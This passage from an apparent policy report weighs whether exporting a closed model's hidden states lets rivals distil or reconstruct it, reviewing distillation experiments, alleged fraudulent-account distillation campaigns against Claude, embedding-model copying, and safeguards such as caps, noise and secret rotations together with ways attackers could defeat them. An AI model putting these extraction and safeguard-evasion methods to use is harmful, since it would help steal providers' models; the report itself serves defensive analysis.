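where Σ_TS is the table of covariances between the two models' entries, Σ_TT and Σ_SS are the tables within each model, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotating either model's vectors leaves this loss unchanged.

In the English–Romanian translation experiment, the smallest student was a fifth of the teacher's size. Trained on logits and text alone, it scored 8.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Adding hidden states through a learned map lowered the score to 8.0, but adding them through CKA raised it to 18.7. A student half the teacher's size scored 23.6, 24.6 and 26.3 with the same three methods, and the teacher scored 27.0. With a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 teacher, CKA added 1.2 to 1.9 points, while training with the learned map never converged.

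In their summarisation and translation experiments, the learned map stopped helping when the student was less than about a third of the teacher's size. Guigon and colleagues used learned maps in both of their methods, and both of their students were smaller than that, so a different loss might have extracted more from the same vectors. They also say that better losses or training procedures may be necessary.

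A competitor would probably start from its own model or a public one. The closest test of this is *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-2 and Llama models as teachers and existing smaller models from the same families as students. It multiplied each intermediate hidden state by the output matrix, as if the state came from the last layer, and compared the resulting token probabilities. An outsider would need the teacher's output matrix to do this, but could calculate it from an export of final hidden states and logits.

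For a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters, the average ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 17.6 to 21.1. Matching only one middle layer gave 20.6. Together with the single-layer result on MNLI, this suggests that limiting an export to one layer would not remove most of the benefit for this type of distillation.

The improvement looks smaller when a language model grades the answers. On one test set, the student's ROUGE-L score rose from 23.2 to 25.2, nearly half the way to the teacher's 27.6. GPT-4o mini's grade for the student rose only from 14.4 to 15.0, compared with 23.9 for the teacher. Nearly three quarters of the average ROUGE-L gain came from two other test sets, for which Dhakal and colleagues report no such grades.

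### Reasons for the disagreement

The studies with large gains used much less data than Guigon and colleagues, whose larger student trained on up to 168 billion tokens. Dasgupta and Cohn's translation students saw at most about a billion tokens in their main distillation stage, and Dhakal and colleagues used about 15,000 instructions. Hidden states may help a student learn faster at first, but the advantage may fade as it sees more text. That would fit Guigon and colleagues' idea of a better starting point, although no study here varied the amount of data enough to test this explanation. If it is right, hidden states would be most useful to a rival in areas where examples are scarce or expensive.

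Guigon and colleagues suggest that the stage of training also matters. Most earlier studies started with a student that already represented language well, or trained it for a single task. Learning language from random weights is a much bigger problem, and having the right internal vectors may help less with it.

Another likely cause is poor tuning of the standard method used for comparison. Guigon and colleagues note that researchers who propose a hidden-state method often tune it more carefully than the standard one. Dasgupta and Cohn gave all methods the same settings, which avoids favouritism but does not guarantee that the settings suit each method. The student trained without hidden states scored 8.8 BLEU, compared with the teacher's 27, which suggests that it had trained badly.

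Published gains also do not always carry over to other experiments. *Beyond Logits* (2025) reported that matching hidden states and their changes between layers improved distillation on various tasks. When Dhakal and colleagues ran this method on their smallest student, it scored 17.9, only slightly above their baseline without hidden states, which scored 17.6. A plain squared-error loss reached 20.4. MiniLLM, which uses the teacher to assess answers the student writes, reached 21.3 without hidden states, slightly more than DistillLens.

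Many studies also give each method the same number of tokens, even when some methods need more computation per token. DistillLens multiplies several hidden states per token by an output matrix with tens of thousands of rows, which makes training slower than with logits alone. A rival with a fixed budget could instead use that extra computation to train on more text.

These results suggest that hidden states help a small student modestly if the rival already has logits and plenty of data. Consistent with this, most published distillation work uses only outputs, even though model owners can use every hidden state of their own teachers. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, for example, trained on logits alone because this recovered accuracy well and was simpler. However, hidden states might be more useful to an outsider without logits than to an owner.

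### Training each block separately

Researchers can also divide the teacher into blocks and train a replacement for each one separately. *Blockwisely Supervised Neural Architecture Search with Knowledge Distillation* (2019) did this with image networks. Each replacement block receives the vectors that entered the teacher's block and learns to produce the vectors that came out. *Pipe-BD* (2023) explains that each block is a smaller learning problem than the whole network, so training tends to converge faster.

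This is much closer to what providers fear, because the training data are the same pairs of vectors that a transcoder needs. For a feed-forward block, each token's pair is a complete training example. To train a whole layer, the recipient also needs the vectors for earlier tokens in the same text, because attention combines them.

The largest experiment of this kind is *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024), in which the chipmaker NVIDIA set out to make Meta's Llama 3.1 70B cheaper to run. The researchers trained several smaller replacements for each attention and feed-forward block, some with fewer attention keys and values and some with fewer neurons. The loss was the squared error of the replacement's output divided by the squared size of the original output, so a loss of 0.01 means a typical error of about 10 per cent. They then chose the best combination of blocks for a given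 speed, which gave a model with 51 billion parameters.

Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues trained the blocks on one billion tokens, and the assembled model scored 78.4 per cent on MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects. The original model scored 81.7 per cent. Training on 250 million tokens gave almost the same result, 78.3 per cent. Training only on English books from Project Gutenberg gave 74.8 per cent, so the blocks worked fairly well on subjects that the training text rarely covered.

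These figures are less alarming because the blocks started from the original model's weights rather than random ones. Narrower feed-forward blocks kept the most useful of the original neurons, and some blocks were not replaced at all. In another test, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues only deleted blocks, without training replacements, and the resulting model, which ran at a similar speed, still scored 75.4 per cent. Most of the performance therefore came from the original weights, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well an outsider could do without them.

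Another weakness of separate training is that each block learns from the original model's vectors but, in the finished model, receives slightly wrong vectors from the replacement block below it. These errors can grow from layer to layer, so the team then trained the assembled model as a whole. They first compared several losses, using about five billion tokens for each. The table gives the results on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten.

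| Loss for training the whole model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.39% | 8.67 |
| Ordinary text | 78.55% | 7.71 |
| Logits | 79.33% | 8.68 |
| Hidden states | 79.40% | 8.74 |
| Logits and hidden states | 79.61% | 8.87 |
| Original Llama 3.1 70B | 81.66% | 8.93 |

Training on hidden states alone worked about as well as training on logits alone, so exported hidden states could give a rival a substitute for the log-probabilities that frontier interfaces no longer return. The comparison used ordinary text, though. Answers written by the original model would probably have been a stronger alternative, and a rival can get those from any interface. After training on 45 billion tokens with both logits and hidden states, the smaller model reached 80.2 per cent on MMLU.

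NVIDIA's later work depends even more on the original weights. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) reduced OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion parameters. They removed about a quarter of its experts and limited how much earlier text eight of its attention layers could use. Then they trained the result on 84 billion tokens from the original model and applied reinforcement learning, without changing the remaining experts. The smaller model matched or slightly beat the original on average. This shows how well a model performs after pruning, but it doesn't show how well an outsider without the original weights could copy it.

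### Draft models that use hidden states

Some companies already train small models on a large model's hidden states to speed up text generation through speculative decoding. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. This saves time only if the small model often predicts what the large model would have written.

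EAGLE-3, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, gives the draft model the large model's hidden states as input. Yu, Xiong and colleagues describe later work that trains draft models on exported hidden states so that the large model accepts more of their proposals. The training data for these draft models resemble a research export because they pair the large model's hidden states with the text that followed.

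Even a good draft model cannot replace the large model. It predicts a few tokens from hidden states that the large model has just computed, so the large model has already done most of the computation. An outsider could train a draft model on an export, but could use it only if the provider supplied new hidden states live. The draft model's success shows that hidden states contain a lot of information about the next few tokens, which is unsurprising because the large model computes its predictions from them.

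### A full-size student trained on every layer

None of these studies tested the case that should worry providers most, in which a rival receives hidden states from every layer and trains a student with the teacher's size and general design. The student would start from random weights, and each of its layers would learn separately from the inputs and outputs of the corresponding teacher layer.

Training a full-size student on hidden states will probably work better than the experiments with small students did. A student of the same width as the teacher needs no learned map between its hidden states and the teacher's. If it also has the same design, the teacher's own weights are a perfect solution. Learning a single layer is also a much shallower problem than learning the whole network. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for each token provide 4,096 target numbers for each of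 32 layers, while ordinary text provides only the identity of the next token.

The data would be no larger than existing research exports. For a model like Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream before the first layer and after each of the 80 layers takes about 1.3 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision. One billion tokens, the amount Puzzle used for block training, would take about 1.3 petabytes, less than a tenth of what the first *Gemma Scope* saved.

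The main unknown is how many tokens randomly initialised layers would need. If training the layers separately took 100 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as Puzzle used, the rival would still need less than 1 per cent of the more than 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.1 70B. However, the export would grow to about 130 petabytes, more than Google DeepMind stored for *Gemma Scope 2*, and storage and transfer would become serious obstacles.

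In Puzzle, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B random weights and trained it on 10 billion tokens. It scored 23.4 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing. They do not specify the loss for that run, so it can't be treated as a test of training each layer separately on its inputs and outputs. The result does show that the right architecture and a few billion tokens are not enough on their own.

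Even if every layer learned quickly, small errors might accumulate over 80 layers, and rare kinds of text might rely on parts of the model that the export barely covered. The rival could reduce both problems by training the assembled model on the teacher's final hidden states or its text, as NVIDIA did with Puzzle. It is also unknown how much of this later training a student that started from random weights would need.

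Researchers could test this without access to a closed model. They could take an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B, reset a copy to random weights, and train each layer on the original's activations for 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens. They could then train an identical student on text written by the original, with the same amount of computation. The difference between the two students would measure the marginal risk of exporting every layer's hidden states far more directly than any of the experiments with small students or copied weights.

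## Copying of deployed models without bulk hidden-state access

According to Anthropic and three US agencies, several Chinese developers have distilled closed American models on a very large scale by collecting their text output. These campaigns give some idea of what rivals can already get without exported hidden states. Commercial embedding services are closer to hidden-state export because they sell vectors computed inside closed models, and researchers have used those vectors to train cheap copies.

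### Text collected through fraudulent accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

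Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use and long multi-step tasks. Some were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces worked solutions for a student model to imitate. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

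The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table divides this total between the companies on the assumption that their exchanges had the same average length.

| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1–4 billion |
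| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 30–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120–320 billion |

The think tank's paper *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that even a third of the total would exceed, by orders of magnitude, the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model. A third of the total is 8 to 21 times that amount. But the companies' shares were far from equal. Among the exchanges that Anthropic detected, MiniMax's and Moonshot's shares were larger than the R1 dataset, but DeepSeek's was probably smaller.

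In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and calls distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly used ordinary interfaces, cloud platforms, resellers and premium subscriptions shared between developers. These products provide a model's output but do not normally include its hidden states.

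The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. This is a reason to be careful with the list of models, but it does not refute the broader accusation.

### Replies from Moonshot and Beijing

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude. None had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A White House adviser later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model, and a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, responded in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that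 Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Several outside experts also criticised the lack of evidence and noted that copyright does not protect a model's output.

Xian's point is a good argument against the view that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5. It does not rule out a smaller contribution from Fable 5, because fine-tuning an almost finished model on new text takes much less time than training one. If Anthropic's description is correct, MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, so a developer with accounts already in place could start collecting that text just as quickly.

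China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. According to Global Times's *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance and international cooperation, but told reporters she had not read the specific reports.

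These replies are mostly about whether distillation is wrong, and less about whether the companies did it. The legal and ethical dispute has little bearing on the marginal risk of exporting hidden states, which depends on how closely a competitor can copy a model from its text outputs alone.

### How much text distillation helped

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones.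 Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Neither side can easily prove its case. CNAS notes that a direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, which could be because those skills are easier to distil, or equally because Chinese developers concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

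CNAS infers that distillation must be worthwhile because capable companies in a very competitive market put so much effort into it. It is reasonable to infer that distillation helps, but the companies' effort doesn't show how much. Text costs little to collect, so even a modest improvement could justify a large campaign.

Outsiders may at least be able to check whether a model learned from a particular teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspected student with an earlier version of itself. They measure how much better the newer version predicts each possible teacher's answers:

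score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the newer version

Suppose a student model's loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.5 to 1.2 from one version to the next, while its loss on teacher B's answers fell from 1.1 to 1.0. The newer version still predicts B's answers better, but A is more likely to be the teacher because the improvement is larger. In controlled tests with 19 students and four possible teachers, comparing improvements in this way identified the right teacher every time. Choosing the teacher whose answers the student predicted best, without looking at the earlier version, was right at most 29 per cent of the time for any teacher.

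The controlled tests used students with a single teacher and one final round of fine-tuning. The US agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, so identifying which teachers a model learned from is much harder in the real cases. The method could also show only that a model had learned from a teacher's text, not how much that text had improved it.

### Copies of commercial embedding models

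An embedding model turns a text into one vector, so that a search engine can find documents whose vectors are close to the query's. It usually computes this vector from its final hidden states, for example by averaging them. A company that sells embeddings from a closed model therefore already exports something close to a hidden state. It returns only one vector per text, though, while a research export would include one per token.

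Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied the leading embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere. They took about 8.7 million passages and search queries from a public dataset, bought each model's vectors for them, and trained BERT models of two sizes to produce the same vectors. BERT's vectors usually had fewer dimensions than the originals, so they added a learned linear map to match the sizes, much like the maps used in hidden-state distillation. The training loss depended only on the angle between BERT's vector and the original.

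The vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Training the larger student took 268 hours on one rented GPU and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300. At two bytes per number, the OpenAI vectors would fill only about 53 GB.

The next table shows how well the larger student ranked documents, scored from 0 to 100. For each model, the first test used the same document collection as the training data, and the second used 17 other collections.

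| Original model | Test documents | Original | Copy | Copy for queries, original for documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Same collection | 71.1 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| Cohere | 17 other collections | 52.8 | 47.1 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI | Same collection | 71.7 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI | 17 other collections | 52.5 | 46.7 | 47.4 |

On familiar documents, the Cohere copy performed as well as the original. On other collections, each copy kept about 89 per cent of its original's score, which is useful but well short of a full replacement. The last column is stronger evidence that the copies learned the original models' coordinates. A customer could store documents with Cohere's model and search them with the copy, losing less than one point on average.

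Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it started from a version of BERT. Tamber and colleagues inferred that origin partly from the tokenizer, which Cohere had published. A smaller student trained on 100,000 vectors, which would have cost less than a dollar, scored 67.5 on familiar documents, while the equivalent OpenAI copy scored 59.4. A seemingly harmless detail such as the tokenizer can therefore help a copier if it points to a public model with similar weights. It would help much less with a language model trained from scratch.

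Copying a commercial embedding model saved some work, but a good model could also be trained cheaply without it. Tamber and colleagues cite another team that trained a model from the smaller BERT without copying OpenAI's or Cohere's. That model scored 55.1 on a standard set of search tests, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's and 55.0 for Cohere's.

Later researchers treat this kind of copying as an established threat. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes further work that copied commercial embedding models into BERT using only ordinary paid access. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes marking the vectors so that owners can recognise a copy.

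The results show that an outsider with read-only access can learn to predict a closed model's vectors from text without knowing its architecture. But the vector is the whole product of an embedding model. If a provider exported the residual stream from layer 20 of a language model, a student that predicted it perfectly would imitate only the layers up to that point, and the rival would still have to train the rest. Computing a vector good enough for search is also much easier than writing working software, which a BERT model with 340 million parameters could not do however well it was trained.

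### What the record leaves out

Anthropic's account of the 2026 campaigns covers only text. This is poor evidence that exporting hidden states would be safe, because rivals cannot take data a provider does not return. Bucknall and Trager's review suggests that outsiders have rarely had such data to misuse.

Misuse of an export might also be harder to notice. Anthropic traced the campaigns through account details, IP addresses and repetitive prompts, which it could observe because the companies had to keep sending requests. Someone who has stored activations can train on them without contacting the provider again. If the student model became a commercial product, the provider might suspect distillation but be unable to tell whether the developer had used hidden states or text.

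### The argument that export adds little

The case for exporting hidden states despite the risk of distillation rests on three premises. Rivals can already distil the model through its text. Hidden states would make their students only slightly better or cheaper. And the provider would give the data to a small number of vetted researchers, whereas almost anyone can buy text. In its simplest form, the expected harm that export adds is

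p · (V_both − V_text)

where p is the probability that a rival gets the data, V_both is the value of a student trained on text and hidden states, and V_text is the value of one trained on text alone. If p is 2 per cent and the hidden states would be worth an extra $50 million to the rival, the expected harm is $1 million. It is small if either factor is small enough, so the argument can survive some doubt about one of them.

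There is good evidence that text distillation works, though Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. Providers have tried to limit it by hiding their models' detailed reasoning, but this gives only partial protection. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to write plausible reasoning from the answers and short summaries that a closed model returns. Student models trained on this invented reasoning did much better on mathematics than those trained on the answers and summaries alone.

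The second premise has weaker support. In the best-controlled experiment, hidden states gave almost no benefit to a small student that already had logits. Rivals of frontier companies usually have only text, so they might gain more from hidden states, but there is no good measurement of how much.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how the provider runs the scheme. It is more likely to hold under a contract with ten laboratories than in a research programme that anyone with a university address can join. Anthropic reported that educational accounts and security research programmes were among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A research label therefore does not prove that the recipient is harmless, and a determined rival would have a reason to pose as a researcher if that were the only way to get activations.

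### Equal-sized students and leaked datasets

The companies accused of distillation build large models of their own, so the experiments with small students may be misleading for them. If training a full-size student layer by layer worked well, V_both could be much larger than V_text.

Companies such as Moonshot, however, already have strong models, which they can improve with text whatever their architecture. To match every layer of the teacher, they would probably have to set those models aside and train a new one with the teacher's design, starting from random weights. The exported activations might also come from text that doesn't show the abilities a rival wants to copy. The campaigns that Anthropic described targeted Claude's work on difficult coding and tool-use tasks, and an export computed on ordinary web pages would contain none of that work. This second objection is weaker if recipients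 can choose the text, or if the export includes the model's own answers.

The risk of a leak is the more serious objection to the third premise. A provider can close accounts that collect text, even if new ones soon replace them, but it cannot recall a dataset that someone has copied. Once the dataset is public, the number of researchers vetted no longer matters. People could also return to it years later with better methods, and recovery attacks on transformer blocks improved quickly during 2026.

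The gains from text distillation can't be recalled either. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil that developer's model. The commercial value of old data probably also falls quickly, as MiniMax's rush to the newest Claude suggests. A dataset large enough for distillation would also be hard to move unnoticed. At about four bytes per token, 400 billion tokens of text fill 1.6 terabytes, while a single layer's hidden states for the same text would fill about 6.6 petabytes in a model with a width of 8,192.

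Export size does not protect against weight reconstruction, because the 47-gigabyte export that would in principle reveal all the matrices inside Llama 3.1 8B's layers would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Text distillation, by contrast, cannot recover the original weights, however much text is used. The record of text distillation is therefore a reason to worry less about hidden states that only help to train a student, but it does not justify exporting both the inputs and the outputs of a weight matrix.

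## Rate limits, restricted layers and other safeguards

A provider can refuse to export a weight matrix's inputs together with its outputs and still give researchers plenty to work with. Other safeguards seem just as sensible but either protect the model less or block research as well as theft. The easiest of these to set up is a cap on the number of tokens.

### Why a token cap cannot protect an exposed matrix

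The down-projection matrix in a model like Llama 3.1 70B has 28,672 columns, so an outsider who has its inputs and outputs needs about that many independent tokens to solve for it. The smallest *Gemma Scope* dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, about 140,000 times as many. If a provider spread those 4 billion tokens over a year, a researcher would receive about 11 million a day, and a thief with the same allowance would have enough to solve for the matrix in under four minutes.

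Some SAEs need much less data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with about 50 million tokens, although it used 500 million to work out how to rescale the vectors. Even 50 million is more than 1,700 times the number needed to recover the matrix. A cap low enough to protect the matrix would leave researchers with only probes and other methods that need a few thousand vectors.

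The volume of data doesn't distinguish SAE training from distillation either. NVIDIA trained Puzzle's replacement blocks on one billion tokens, fewer than any *Gemma Scope* SAE was trained on. Guigon and colleagues used up to 168 billion tokens.

A limit on bytes would work slightly better than a limit on tokens. At two bytes per number, the hidden states for 8 billion tokens from one site in a model of width 8,192 take up 131 TB, about a tenth of the space needed for 1 billion tokens from every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. But a byte limit helps only because it restricts the number of layers a user can export, which the provider can do directly. A byte limit would also prevent users from training a set of SAEs for every layer.

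Any cap also has to apply to all users' queries combined. Carlini and colleagues considered rate limits as a defence against their logit attack and pointed out that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to pool records of everyone's queries, which creates privacy risks. This is less of a problem for an export to a few named laboratories than for a public interface.

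### One site, or different text for each site

Restricting which sites are exported works much better. If a provider exports the residual stream from only one site in the middle of the network, nobody receives both the input and the output of any weight matrix. Researchers can still train probes and sparse autoencoders on the exported states.

Users cannot train transcoders unless they have both the input and the output of the feed-forward block. Lieberum and colleagues recorded their transcoders' inputs just after the normalisation step that precedes the block. An outsider with such data has the exact vectors that enter and leave the block, with no normalisation in between to complicate an attempt to copy it.

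The provider has to enforce the layer restriction across all requests. Otherwise a recipient could request layer 20 in March and layer 21 in June, submit the same text both times, and match up the vectors. Two laboratories that received different layers could do the same by sharing their data.

A provider that chooses the text itself can allow more access by using different documents for each site. Researchers could then train an SAE on every layer, since each SAE needs only one vector per token, but they would never have two vectors for the same token. They therefore could not follow a token from layer to layer, which matters a great deal for tracing how the model reaches an answer.

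Unmatched data may not be completely safe. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates text embeddings from one model's space into another's without paired examples. This falls well short of recovering a layer's weights, because two sets of vectors can match well overall even if the method pairs individual tokens wrongly.

Limiting export to a single layer does little to prevent distillation. In the DistillLens experiments, matching one middle layer kept most of the benefit of matching several. Exporting even one layer also reveals the model's hidden width. Carlini and colleagues suggest disguising the width at the final layer. They added dimensions of random noise to GPT-2 Small, which made the model look 1,024 wide instead of 768. A provider could pad exported vectors in a similar way, but knowing the width helps a rival so little that this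 hardly seems worth the trouble.

### Logits, the first layers and inserted vectors

Withholding the logits and the final hidden state protects the output matrix and removes the more useful signal for distillation. This mainly hinders researchers who want to see how a feature changes the next-token scores. The provider could do that calculation itself and return the most affected tokens without their scores.

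Withholding the residual stream before the first layer protects the embedding table and barely hinders research. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) describes a similar precaution in a method for hiding users' prompts from whoever runs the GPU. The method keeps the first few layers and the last layer entirely inside an enclave, as one of several precautions against attackers who know some of the text.

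Refusing chosen-input access stops the attacks that measure curvature. It also has a serious drawback, because it rules out patching and steering, which are among the best ways to test whether a feature causes a behaviour.

A provider could reduce this drawback by letting users insert vectors into the hidden states but returning only text, which is enough for many steering experiments. Carlini and colleagues proposed separating logit bias from log-probabilities in the same way, because having both made their attack ten times cheaper.

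A rate limit might work for researchers who need both, although it wouldn't for SAEs. A patching study with 1,000 prompts, 32 layers and 10 token positions inserts about 10,000 vectors per layer. On Zheng and colleagues' schedule, recovering one layer the size of Llama 3.1 8B's would take 10.9 million queries. Better attacks will probably need fewer, but any attack would need at least about 53,000 returned vectors to recover the whole layer at the same precision, because the layer has 218 million weights and each vector has 4,096 numbers. A cap of 50,000 returned vectors per layer would allow the study and stay below that minimum. The cap would fail if the attacker could combine those vectors with a bulk export from the same two sites, or if several users pooled their allowances.

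### Rounding and noise in the NIST test

Hasan and Vassilev tested whether less exact outputs would stop their attack on a small vision transformer. They rounded each output to four decimal places in one test and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 in the other.

With the attack's usual settings, both defences appeared to work. The average cosine similarity between the recovered and true directions fell to 0.3255 with rounding and 0.3295 with noise, close to the value expected for random directions, and no recovered direction reached a similarity of 0.90.

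The attacker can respond by making larger changes to the input. The attack estimates curvature from outputs at points a distance h apart, and its error has two parts. One grows with h², because the curvature varies more over a larger distance. The other is the output error divided by h², so increasing h from 0.01 to 0.30 makes this part 900 times smaller.

| Step size h | Alignment with rounding | Alignment with noise |
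|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3255 | 0.3295 |
| 0.05 | 0.3875 | 0.3348 |
| 0.10 | 0.6901 | 0.4034 |
| 0.20 | 0.9135 | 0.7513 |
| 0.30 | 0.9188 | 0.9081 |

At the largest step size, the attack did almost as well as it had without any defence. An attacker would not know the true directions, but could try several step sizes and keep the one whose solution best fits the measured curvature. Each step size requires another 8,193 queries. Hasan and Vassilev conclude that a defender has to test noise against an attacker who adjusts to it, but not that noise can never work.

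The disturbances in this test were also small. Rounding a number close to 1 to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.004, about 80 times the largest error from rounding to four decimals. The test therefore does not show how well this attack would work on bfloat16 outputs. Zheng and colleagues did recover synthetic layers in that format, but with a different method.

Noise does even less to protect an exposed matrix in a bulk export, because least squares averages it out. Going from 14,336 tokens to a billion cuts the error from independent output noise by a factor of about 260. Noise in the inputs is harder to remove, but an attacker who knows how much the provider added can subtract its expected contribution from X · Xᵀ. The provider must also add the same noise each time the same text is requested, or the attacker can average the repeats.

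Lower precision does little harm to research. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained 32-bit SAEs on activations from Gemma running in bfloat16. However, noise strong enough to hide a weight matrix would probably also hide the weaker features researchers hope to find.

### A secret rotation that stays the same

A provider could also multiply every exported vector by a secret rotation matrix. This changes the individual numbers but preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. Rotating a vector with 4,096 entries takes 16.8 million multiplications, about 0.2 per cent of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process one token.

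SAE training works as well as before. If the model represents French text by a direction v, the exported vectors represent it by R · v, and the SAE learns that direction instead. The same documents activate the feature, so a researcher reading them would interpret it the same way.

Copying also works as well with rotated vectors as with the originals. Suppose a matrix with a single row computes y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the secret rotation turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). Least squares on the rotated inputs and true outputs gives the row (−3, 2). This differs from the original row, (2, 3), but gives the correct output for rotated vectors, since −3 · (−x₂) + 2 · x₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂. The copy works if all its parts use the same rotated coordinates.

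*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact to let a server run a model without access to the hidden states in their usual coordinates. The server applies rotated weights to rotated hidden states and still produces the right answers. A fixed rotation therefore doesn't prevent someone from running a model. It doesn't prevent distillation either, because a learned map between student and teacher can include the rotation.

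### A rotation that changes with every batch

If the provider in the example does not rotate the next batch, least squares gives (2, 3) instead of (−3, 2), and a recipient who pools the two batches gets a row that fits neither. If the provider applies a new random rotation to every batch, the recipient cannot combine the batches to solve for a matrix. But the direction for French text also changes with each batch, so SAEs, transcoders and probes fail as well.

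The closest test of this idea comes from shared training, in which strangers' computers each hold a few layers of a model. A participant could collect every layer by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name. To prevent this, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, insert a random invertible matrix and its inverse between neighbouring groups of layers, merging the matrix into the weights on one side and the inverse into the weights on the other. The two cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but layers collected at different times no longer fit together.

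Long's team applied 10,000 such changes to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and perplexity rose by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. Making a change every 30 seconds while the model was in use increased delay by about 3 per cent, network traffic by 0.1 per cent and GPU memory use by 10 per cent. The changes increased training time by 1.6 per cent.

Long and colleagues then attacked a Llama model by combining layers taken at different times. The combined model's perplexity started above 60,000, about as bad as with random weights. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch. This is strong evidence that weights in mismatched coordinates are of little use, even to someone who has all of them. The team also acknowledges that its method hinders research, because it prevents people from inspecting the weights or checking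 activations for unwanted correlations.

The protection fails if the same inputs pass through the model at two times and an attacker collects enough of the resulting vectors. The two sets satisfy X₂ = X₁ · T, so the attacker can solve for the matrix T that links them. Long and colleagues consider this impractical in shared training, where the system sends random data to each participant, but a researcher who chooses the text for an export can easily submit the same documents in two batches. Belikov and Fedotov guard against a similar attack by tracking token frequencies and adding random tokens if known ones repeat too often.

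Even a few repeated texts might help an attacker. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, studied databases whose owners hid the records with a secret rotation or reflection. On a dataset with 16 dimensions, an attacker who knew four original records could estimate another to within 7 per cent, with a probability above 0.8. They also describe an earlier attack that needs no known records, only a moderately large sample from the same source. It matches the directions in which the sample varies most with those in the rotated data. Large batches of ordinary text might be open to the same attack, because their main directions would be similar.

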